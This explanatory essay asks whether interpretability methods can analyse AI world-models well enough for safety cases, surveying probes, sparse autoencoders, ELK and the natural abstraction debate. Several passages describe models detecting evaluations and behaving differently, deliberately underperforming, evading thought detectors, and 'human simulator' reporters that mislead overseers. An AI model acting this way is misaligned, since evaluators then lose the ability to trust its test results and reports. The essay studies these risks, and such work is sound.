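# Whether learned world-models can be analysed well enough for safety evaluation

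## What it means to analyse a learned world-model

A world-model is the part or aspect of a system that represents how things are and how they change, and that the system uses to predict and plan. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives there before acting. Early AI programmers wrote such models by hand. Present systems learn whatever model they have from data, and its parts are unlabelled. Researchers disagree about whether people can analyse a learned world-model well enough to judge the system safe.

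### Networks and training

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces any negative number with zero. Nearly all of the network's parameters are weights. Training sets the parameters, which then stay fixed while the network runs. The numbers that the neurons produce on a particular input are called activations. A chatbot uses the same parameters to answer a question about cooking as one about chemistry, but its activations differ.

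Training starts from random parameters. The network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This repeats over an enormous number of examples. No programmer specifies what any neuron or layer should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of image networks, in which early layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces and objects.

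Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Some of these mechanisms are odd. One small network learned clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 makes 2) by a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards. Some image classifiers identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

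Anyone who holds a learned world-model's parameters can print every number and repeat every step of its computation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But they don't know what the numbers mean. Interpretability is the study of a trained network's internals to find out what the network represents and computes.

### A ball in flight

A program that predicts the path of a ball thrown straight up can contain a simple world-model. The program stores two numbers, the ball's height and its upward speed. At each time step, it lowers the speed to account for gravity, then uses the speed to update the height. If the ball starts at 10 metres per second, the program predicts that it will be about 5 metres up after one second and back on the ground after two. The two numbers and the updating rule are the world-model. It can leave out the ball's colour because, according to the survey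 *World Models* (2026), a world-model has to represent only what useful prediction and control require. The program can also plan. To find a throw that just reaches a window 3 metres up, it runs the rule for many starting speeds and picks one, without throwing anything.

Another program could store a table of recorded throws and look up the answer. On those throws, nobody could distinguish the two programs by their outputs. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a lookup table for tic-tac-toe to make the same point, that perfect accuracy does not show that a system models anything.

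The interesting case is a neural network that someone has trained on film clips of thrown balls. Nobody mentioned height or speed to it. Are they in there? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg offer a test. Write w for the real scene, α for the camera that turns the scene into pixels, and f for the layers that turn pixels into activations. Let φ be a simple description that a person could make directly, say the height and speed by tape measure and stopwatch. The activations contain a world-model if there is a simple function g such that

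φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

In words, a simple readout g of the activations gives the same height as measuring the ball. The readout must be simple because a sufficiently elaborate g could compute the height from almost any scrambled version of the pixels, and the discovery would then be about g rather than the network.

They also require, for the model to count as learned, that no equally simple function can compute the same description directly from the input. A model of a white ball on a black background fails this condition, because the ball's height is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. That shortcut doesn't work in a cluttered room. They cover only the current state of the world and leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could meet their criteria and still have only half of a world-model as defined above.

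Engineers sometimes build the world-model as a separate component. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) split an agent into a large network, which first learned to model the environment, and a small controller, which then learned to act using that model. Such a world-model is explicit, meaning that its designers know where it is, though they did not write its contents. A language model, which learns to predict the next piece of text, has no such component. It may have no world-model at all, and any it does have is implicit, mixed in with the machinery for grammar and everything else. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) calls the evidence mixed. Quanta Magazine favours the sceptical reading that language models contain "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules of thumb that work in familiar situations. Such a system would fall between the ball program and the lookup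 table.

### Features, and why neurons mix them

A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a place, a tense or an intention. A network would be easiest to analyse if each neuron represented one feature. Some neurons in image networks do work that way, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that this seems rare in large language models. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. They explain this by superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons.

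An example with three features and two neurons shows how this works. Each neuron can hold a positive or negative number, and the two values together give a point on a sheet of paper. Features A, B and C are arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the sum of the two neuron values, each multiplied by the matching coordinate of the feature's arrow, with a negative result replaced by zero.

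| Features active | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is exact when one feature is active, but it gets the strengths wrong when two are. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the neurons hold the same values as when no feature is active, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). Neuron 1 responds to every feature, so an analyst who studied it alone would learn very little.

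Superposition is useful when features are rarely active. If three features are each active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers thought it "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks. Neurons that respond to several features don't prove superposition, because a network with enough dimensions for all its features also produces them if its feature directions don't align with its neurons.

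There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties of the input that people can understand, but hesitated because a network that predicts protein structure might rely on a chemical pattern that chemists haven't named yet. This is a problem for safety work because an analyst who searches only for familiar concepts will miss the unfamiliar ones.

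### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe checks for one property that the analyst has specified in advance. The analyst collects inputs with and without the property, records the model's activations on them, and trains a small classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier usually computes only a weighted sum of the activations. The analyst then tests it on new inputs.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a simple probe for the property "this is a test". They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, in which one prompt introduces a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations within the pairs to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lie along it. In all six models they studied, the score at the best layer separated benchmark questions from ordinary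 conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random test prompt and a random real one in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.) Benchmark questions also differ from chat in style, which a probe might detect instead, although *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports signals of this sort that persist when the prompts are rewritten.

Probes can mislead whether they succeed or fail. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues note that a weighted sum can read out many properties even from networks with random parameters. They also describe a small language model in which removing a neuron that detects French text raised the prediction error on French by 8%, but removing such a neuron from a model about a hundred times larger raised the error by only 0.2%. A failed probe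 doesn't show that the information is absent. If a network stores two rare features on one neuron, one as +1 and the other as −1, a weighted sum captures at most half the variance of either, while a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

Analysts test whether a network uses a direction by deleting it from the activations, or adding more of it, and watching the output. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "evaluation" side, models more often produced statements that they were being tested.

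Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties. It is a second network, which analysts train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original as a sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero entry of z. Calling the rebuilt version ĥ, training minimises

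‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty for active entries in z)

where λ sets how strongly to favour short lists. Analysts then look at the inputs that switch on an entry and try to give it a name. On the toy network above, a sparse autoencoder would turn two numbers into three and, with luck, learn the three arrows. Luck matters because a good reconstruction does not guarantee the right directions. The analyst also chooses the length of the list, so a dictionary with 30 million entries is no evidence of 30 million features, and on large models such dictionaries have so far left part of the activations unexplained.

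Shi and colleagues grade findings of this kind by how much they claim. The weakest claim is that a property leaves some statistical trace in the activations. Stronger claims are that a certain kind of decoder reads the property accurately, that analysts have identified the direction the network itself uses to represent it, or that changing the feature changes behaviour by the route they proposed. The strongest claim is that the analysts' account predicts what the network will compute and do in cases they did not use to build it. A faithful explanation, one that describes the computation the model performs, must meet this last standard.

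### Testing behaviour, and its weak point

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some use. Most of the evidence in developers' safety cases comes from behavioural evaluation, in which testers choose inputs, run the system and look only at what it does. This method doesn't require a theory of the system's internals, but the behaviour tested must be a fair sample of behaviour in use.

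That assumption fails if the system can distinguish a test from real use and acts differently in the two. Language models can already make this distinction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 of them transcripts from evaluations and real deployments and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 AUROC, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best within its family. During a test, a model might behave well because it classifies the situation as a test, or badly because it classifies it as a simulation without consequences. It might also underperform on purpose so that testers underrate its abilities.

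*EvalDetectBench* measures only whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it acts on that recognition. A model's own remarks do not settle the matter either. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, a judging model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the few signs it found barely correlated with the probe's score. Still, they report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being under evaluation so often that the results seemed unreliable. These problems explain the interest in examining models' internals, and the proposals that developers should have to show not only good test results but also that they understand their models.

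### Three senses of transparency

"Understanding" a model can mean quite different things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divided transparency into three.

Simulatability is a property of the whole model. A model has it if a person can, within a reasonable time, take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The ball program easily meets this standard, but a network with a billion parameters fails it, because a single pass would take about 32 years at one multiplication per second.

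A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a decision tree might contain all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warned against taking such explanations at face value. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Probes and sparse autoencoders are meant to provide this kind of transparency, with features rather than neurons as the parts.

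Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Lipton found nothing comparable for deep learning.

He did not think that simple kinds of model are inherently transparent, since a huge decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also distinguished all three kinds of transparency from post-hoc explanation, which is given after the fact and may be useful without describing the mechanism. He observed that people explain their own decisions this way, and that human brains have none of the three.

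### Three questions in one

The question "Can we understand the world-model well enough to call the system safe?" contains three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

One question is whether the system contains a world-model at all. A lookup table contains none and can still predict well, and a bag of heuristics might contain fragments of one. Finding no coherent world-model would not show that the system is safe, because a system without one can still do harm and may fail in less predictable places.

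A network might track the height and speed of a ball in a form so tangled that no simple readout recovers them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg include a degree of readability in their definition of a world-model, so by their criteria this network would not have one. That requirement is sensible for experiments, but it means that a negative result may be due to the choice of readout rather than the network. A world-model can also be readable but too large for anyone to read in full.

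To establish safety, an analyst who can read a world-model also needs to find out what the system uses its predictions for. A correct model of a ball's flight works equally well for hitting a basket or a window. Even a model with a harmless purpose can be dangerous. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did survive more often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Using the model for triage would have steered them towards less care. An analyst could read that rule correctly and still approve it, unless they also knew how the hospitals had treated the patients and how doctors meant to use the prediction.

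## The argument that large learned models resist analysis

Some researchers expect analysis to fail long before it can address what a system does with its predictions. The best-known statement of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The list gives his reasons for expecting such a system to kill everyone, and points 25 to 33 concern transparency.

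Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any of this is impossible in principle. He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But nobody has that textbook, and he expects the first serious mistake with a sufficiently powerful system to leave no chance to try again. Being able to inspect a network's parameters therefore doesn't answer his argument, because methods for analysing them have to exist in time and work on the first dangerous system.

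### Yudkowsky's premises

The nine points are separate claims, and some are much stronger than others.

Point 25 is that nobody knows what is going on inside large networks. Researchers can draw graphs of where a language model focuses its attention, but the graphs don't show whether the model was planning to kill anyone. The claim describes the state of research, so it can go out of date.

In the scenario of point 26, analysts do succeed, and find that a medium-strength system is planning murder. They can refuse to run it, but that doesn't show them how to build a stronger system without such plans, and a competitor may build a lethal one two years later. Both limits are real, but they are a weaker objection to safety evaluation than they seem. An evaluation succeeds if it stops a dangerous system from being run, even if it doesn't show how to build a safe one, and careless competitors are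 a problem for every kind of safety test.

Points 28 to 30 concern people's ability to check plans. A system smarter than its overseers considers options they would never think of, and its plans take effect in a world that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky concludes that if people can foresee all the effects of a system's plan, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field. This is too strong as a general rule. People can check a clever plan if it relies on facts they know, and they can check a completed sudoku far more easily than they can solve one. A later point on his list has a better example, an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. An engineer of the time could study the whole design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physics that nobody had discovered.

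Point 31 is that a system that understands its situation can choose its outputs to mislead people, even about how capable it is. Alone, this is a reason to examine the system's internals. It counts against analysis only when combined with point 27, which is that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts also teaches it thoughts the detector misses.

In points 32 and 33, Yudkowsky argues that words express only the surface of human thought, so a powerful system trained on text need not think as people do. He considers it very likely that the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, are "incredibly alien". He offers no measurements, but researchers can test the claim by looking for familiar concepts in networks.

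He would still distrust a reassuring result, because he expects some problems to appear only in highly capable systems. He guesses that the tendency to deceive programmers comes about midway in the order in which problems appear. If so, roughly half of the problems come later, when the system may already be hiding things.

There may be a way around points 28 to 30. A system that plans with a world-model has to predict what its plan will do. If analysts could read that prediction, they wouldn't have to work out the plan's effects themselves.

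### An unlabelled structure that keeps changing

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, pictures a learned world-model as something like a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes stand for facts and whose links record how strongly one fact bears on another. His example has ten million nodes and a billion links. One link runs from node 1984357 to node 9238572 with strength 0.16209. It means, roughly, that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but it has no label saying so. A plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers, and Byrnes asks how anyone would find out whether the plan kills 200 million people.

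He expects the same difficulty with any architecture, because the complexity comes from the world. A person can recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object, and a model that matches this ability has to store, in some form, what distinguishes them.

The structure also changes as the system learns. Byrnes estimates that a person at work consults their world-model about five times a second and revises it as often. A system that learned at that rate would make 144,000 revisions in an eight-hour day, and an inspector who took a minute over each would need 300 working days to check them. Meanwhile, a less careful company would run its systems at full speed. Automatic inspection would be quicker, but someone would have to show that its results were correct.

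The argument from change applies only to systems that keep learning while in use. Present language models don't, so an analyst can study the same model for as long as the developer keeps it in service. The argument from size assumes that a safety verdict requires labels for most of the model's structure. It isn't obvious that it does. If analysts could find the nodes for death and injury and trace a plan's links to them, they wouldn't need to label the nodes for tyres and hubcaps. But they would need to know that they had found all the relevant nodes, including any that correspond to no human word.

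### The guarded vault

Instead of labelling the structure by hand, developers could train the system to describe it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains how this could go wrong. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond.

The AI that runs the vault contains a predictor, a network that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video that the camera would record next. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest. People judge by the video because many sequences are too complicated for them to follow. In one such sequence, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake, so the video looks perfect.

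Something in the predictor's activations must represent the swap, because otherwise the predictor could not have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the real one was gone. This is the latent knowledge of the title, which is inside the network but absent from its output. To reject the plan, people need only an honest answer to the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", not an understanding of how the thief did it.

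So the developers add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. They train it on easy cases in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in hard ones. Write z for the predictor's internal variables and v for what a person can see, namely the actions and the video. Training might produce either of two reporters:

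direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(v)

T converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, for example, T finds the point that contains the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". H works out what a person would conclude from the video.

| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
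|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief leaves a flawless fake | No | No | Yes |

On every training case T(z) = H(v), so the two reporters have exactly the same error, and the data give no reason to prefer either. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator has lower error, because it reproduces the mistake. It gives the answers people would give because training rewarded those answers, not because it has a motive to deceive anyone.

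Christiano and colleagues first tried to repair the method with better data. A human operator could tamper with the vault on purpose and label the results. If people could think of a hundred software flaws and the operator exploited one, the label would record tampering that an observer may well miss. But a simulator that checks all hundred flaws would also give the right label, and it would still miss an attack based on transistor physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but that might take far more resources than training the predictor did. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may be much easier to train than one that can explain why. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might have no node for "diamond", a problem that the report calls ontology mismatch.

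They then tried penalties on the reporter's computation. A penalty on complexity works against the translator when the predictor is large enough, because the translator is then more complex than the simulator. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, but the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human reasoning doesn't. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, though they thought it more promising.

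Another penalty applies to reporters that rely on variables the predictor computes late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the simulator has to wait for the final video. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft itself is still uncertain. A reporter penalised for answering late can therefore say "safe".

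"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) rejects a method once a plausible case can be constructed in which it fails. This is a sensible way to look for a method that always works, but it doesn't estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator. The report says that it is not obvious which reporter training would find, and that there is little reason to think the problem is insurmountable.

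*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of the argument into a theorem. It defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world. Suppose an evaluator rewards the answers it believes and never errs during training, but would err in some situation outside it. If the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is such a simulator. In the paper's example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and is right every time. A system trained on those labels may have learned to detect faults, or only the faults that this engineer would notice.

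The theorem establishes only a possibility, and it relies heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training procedures favour some solutions over others, although nobody knows whether they favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, so the danger exists even without alien concepts. Their result covers only training based on a system's behaviour, and they suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work. The theorem is therefore a reason to try reading a system's internals directly, and it leaves open whether that can be done.

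*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) treats the gap between the two reporters as an empirical matter. It cites findings that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that probes can find directions related to truth without labelled examples. These findings support the claim that networks contain information that their outputs don't reliably express, but they don't show which reporter training would produce. A direction that separates true statements from false ones where people can check may represent "true" or "people think this is true", and only cases in which people are wrong would distinguish the two.

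### Inaccessible information

Paul Christiano had earlier called the general problem "inaccessible information". He defined information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model that provides checkable information also provides it. For example, a model trained to predict the next hour might also predict the next month. All other information is inaccessible. What Alice will say next is accessible, but what she is thinking may not be, even if the model predicts her words by representing her thoughts.

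*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. They can check every forecast against the sky, but they can't learn from those checks whether the network contains anything like a law of gravitation.

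Training a model to explain itself may not help, since people reward explanations that convince them. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of Bob, who refuses ice cream every third day. If he refuses on a cold day, "Bob doesn't want ice cream when it's cold" sounds more plausible than the true explanation. Some facts may not fit human concepts. If exotic nanobots are making Alice cough and people have no concept of nanobots, the nearest human description is "Alice is sick", which leaves out the alarming part. Christiano thought this loss might be tolerable as long as people can still see the consequences that matter to them.

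He didn't expect developers to avoid the problem by using only what they can check. He compared such a developer to a company run entirely on easily measured results, which would neglect its code, its staff and its customers' goodwill until competitors overtook it. So commercial pressure favours systems that use information their owners cannot access.

### Cheng's argument from expert systems

The vault example allows that a correct translation exists. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, denies that a complete one can exist for a large language model (LLM). The argument relies on expert systems, the programs of the 1980s whose makers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as IF-THEN rules. It runs as follows:

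1. Suppose that people can fully explain an LLM.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the LLM does, which contradicts step 2.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities are the ones that rules cannot capture.

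Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. The expert systems people managed to write were weaker than LLMs, but that doesn't show that every possible set of rules is weaker, including rules extracted from an LLM after training. An LLM is a finite program running on a digital computer, and its parameters and arithmetic form a set of rules that describes its behaviour exactly. Cheng can reply that nobody could read such rules, but that is an argument about size, and the history of expert systems doesn't support it.

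The conclusion also goes further than the argument's steps support. If rules cannot capture everything, what they leave out need not contain all the valuable capabilities, or all the dangerous ones.

Cheng attributes the supposed limit to "representation mismatch", meaning that human thought is discrete and an LLM is continuous. But he counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools, and formulas describe continuous processes very well. For example, the rule for the ball in flight describes its motion with two numbers.

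He also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that LLMs can't explain themselves. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, whose axioms a computer could list, can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. This limits what a system can prove, but it doesn't stop the system from describing itself. For example, a program can print its own source code.

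Cheng cites a more useful result from another paper, which uses algorithmic information theory to prove that any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. This is an obstacle for anyone who wants a short explanation that holds without exception, although the failures may occur on inputs that don't matter for safety. Cheng accepts that local and approximate analysis has scientific and safety value, and thinks it should aim to narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

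### Size, foreign concepts and hiding

These arguments describe three different obstacles, and progress on one may do nothing for the others.

| Obstacle | Premises that depend on it | What a reply would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Unread internals (point 25), too many options to check (28), Byrnes's billion links, the failure of short explanations | Automatic labelling that people have good reason to trust, or a safety verdict that needs only a small part of the model |
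| Foreign concepts | Alien thoughts (33), a best model with no node for "diamond", the nanobots | Networks that settle on concepts people share, or a way to check translations of the rest |
| Hiding | Misleading outputs (31), thoughts that escape a detector (27) | Methods that still work when the system resists them |

Even a small network can be hard to understand if it works in an unfamiliar way. The network that learned clock arithmetic had few parts, but researchers needed some time to recognise the Fourier transforms in it. A very large model might use only ordinary concepts and still be too big to analyse. Faster computers would help with that problem, but they wouldn't help analysts recognise a concept that nobody has. Concealment is a separate problem, because a labelling method that works on a thousand cooperative models may fail on the first one that has learned to evade it.

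The human simulator fits none of the rows exactly. Its answers mislead people as a deceiver's would, but the cause is the reward it received in training. *Introduction to inaccessible information* distinguishes the two for this reason. Removing every deceptive motive would not change the human simulator, so developers would need either a training signal that favours the translator or a way to read the predictor without a reporter.

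### The reply that partial analyses already exist

Critics of Yudkowsky have objected that point 25 is false. Researchers have published many analyses of parts of neural networks, and in some cases they can use their findings to control a network's behaviour. His defenders answer that nobody could write by hand the algorithms that a large language model has learned. They add that people who say nobody knows how the brain works don't mean that neuroscience doesn't exist. The critics think that being able to write the algorithms is far too demanding a standard, since a keen player can know a lot about a video game without being able to program it.

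The critics are right about the wording, and their comparison is fair. Partial knowledge can be enough for a safety decision if it covers what the decision depends on. For example, Heidari and colleagues built a probe for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which evaluators badly want to know. But recognising a test is much simpler than planning to kill people, which is what Yudkowsky asked about.

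The other open issue is whether such results carry over to more capable systems. Critics tend to assume that they will. Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt this, but nobody can yet test them on the kind of system he fears. Some evidence from present models counts against the critics. An analyst who used a small language model to estimate how much a French-detecting neuron matters in a much larger one would have been wrong, perhaps because the larger model had other neurons that did the same thing.

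## The argument that a world-model is the readable part of an AI system

Thane Ruthenis shares much of this pessimism about the internals of AI systems, except about the world-model. His essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* imagines tools that let people read and edit an AGI's world-model. People could see what the system knows, add or remove concepts and perhaps run its simulations, while its plans, habits and goals stayed opaque. Ruthenis claims that such tools would be enough to align the system, meaning to get it to pursue what its developers intend, and that no other sufficient approach is easier to achieve. If he is right that world-models are comparatively easy to read, safety evaluators would benefit even if reading them did not solve alignment.

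### Goals about diamonds instead of videos

The SmartVault's developers could score plans only by the predicted video, and Ruthenis thinks this difficulty is general. People care about diamonds, trees and other people, but developers can usually measure only sensor readings. A system trained on those readings may learn to produce good ones by any means.

With a readable world-model, the developers could find the variable that represents the diamond's location and use it to score plans. The plan with the flawless fake would then get a low score despite its perfect video, and the developers wouldn't need to train a reporter.

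Ruthenis describes three ways to use such a score. Developers could fine-tune the existing system on it. They could keep the world-model, discard the rest and train a new decision-making part on top, so that no goals carry over from the old system. Or they could write the decision-making part by hand, as a search through the world-model for plans that lead to the desired state. He suspects the search algorithm is fairly simple, because most of a planner's power comes from the knowledge it searches. The ball program's search for a throw is a tiny example of such a search.

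Fine-tuning looks the least promising. One commenter on the essay called it much more hopeless than the alternatives, and Yudkowsky's point 27 suggests why. If developers train a system against a reading of its world-model, they also reward changes that make the reading wrong. Freezing the world-model removes that danger, but a new decision-making part could still find plans whose effects the frozen model mispredicts.

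But a developer who discards most of a system has not evaluated it. The two more promising methods build a different system, and Ruthenis later proposed in his *Research Agenda* to construct world-models without any agent attached. So even if his first claim is true, an evaluator might still be unable to judge an already trained system.

The developers also need a goal worth stating. Ruthenis suggests human values, a willingness to accept correction, or doing what the author of an instruction meant. Another commenter was very optimistic about finding the concept of a chair in a world-model but pessimistic about finding "human values", and doubted even "humans" if the concept has to cover cases such as uploaded minds. Safety evaluation needs less than this, since an inspector of the vault could use just the concept "diamond", though one looking for murder plans would need "person" and "death".

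### Why a world-model might have one format

Ruthenis's main argument for readability is about interfaces. He expects that when two complex, specialised systems work together, a channel will form between them that carries compressed messages in a stable format. He compares this format to the grammar of a human language, or to the strict rules one program follows when sending requests to another.

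Many parts of an AI system use its world-model, including the planner and learned habits such as "if a car is coming, stop". The planner needs access to all the facts in the model because any of them might turn out to matter. A common format for concepts avoids the problems of giving each one its own encoding. If a system had 10,000 separately encoded concepts and 50 parts that used them, each part would need 10,000 decoders, and a change to one encoding during training could break 50 decoders.

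Analysts could work out the format once and then read the whole world-model, instead of naming features one at a time as they do with a sparse autoencoder. This wouldn't work for habits, because only a habit's inputs and outputs have to fit the common format. Its internal workings can take any form that gets results. Plans also need a stable format, because a planner has to return to its own earlier plans. Ruthenis expects that format to be harder to decode than the world-model's, and less likely to resemble anything in human thought.

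This is a plausible argument for a regular structure, but a regular structure can still be unreadable. Byrnes's imagined network has a uniform format, yet an inspector who knew the format could follow every link from a node without learning that the node relates to tyres. Ruthenis relies on a separate hypothesis about concepts to get from format to meaning.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

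John Wentworth sets out this hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It combines three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- A wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn to use approximately the same summaries.

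A gear, for example, consists of a huge number of vibrating atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth also describes balls bouncing in a box without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about their positions grows with every collision, until the only useful facts left, even for an alien physicist, are the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box.

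If the hypothesis is true, foreign concepts are a much smaller obstacle than Yudkowsky expects. Wentworth calls it an empirical claim, and when he proposed it he said that researchers lacked the tools to test it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites some encouraging signs. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly identified the concept before they hear the word. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations, many of which people can recognise. But networks that learn from human text and photographs might pick up human concepts by imitation, so these similarities are weak evidence about what other systems would learn.

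The hypothesis also doesn't cover every concept. Ruthenis points out that a system could group people by ethnicity, profession or political movement, and that nobody can recover the concept of a mathematician from the ethnic groups. A commenter objected that, depending on its training, a system may contain several rough versions of one human concept and lack other concepts entirely. Ruthenis accepted that a system learns only the groupings it has a use for, but expected most of his proposed goals to be concrete enough to avoid this. A missing or duplicated concept is a serious problem for an evaluator, since a search for "injury" could find one version while the planner uses another.

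### Natural latents and the biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell make part of the hypothesis precise. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Write X₁ and X₂ for two parts of the world, and Λ for a latent. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

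Mediation means that the parts are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for any dependence between them. The entropy H measures, in bits, how uncertain someone remains about Λ after seeing one part. Redundancy means that either part alone determines Λ, up to a small error ε. With many parts, a looser version requires only that Λ can still be worked out when any few of them are missing.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. For someone who doesn't know this, each toss provides a little evidence about the others, because a run of heads suggests that the coin favours heads. Someone who knows the bias can't predict the next toss any better by looking at earlier ones, so the bias satisfies mediation. After 1,000 tosses, an observer's estimate of the bias will usually be within 3 percentage points of 70%. Dropping any single toss changes that estimate by at most about a tenth of a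 point, so the bias also satisfies the looser version of redundancy.

The coin's bias doesn't satisfy the strict version if each toss counts as a separate part. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, one head raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 2/3 but leaves the bias very uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell therefore divide the tosses into large batches. Two batches of 1,000 tosses give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and the bias is an approximate natural latent between them.

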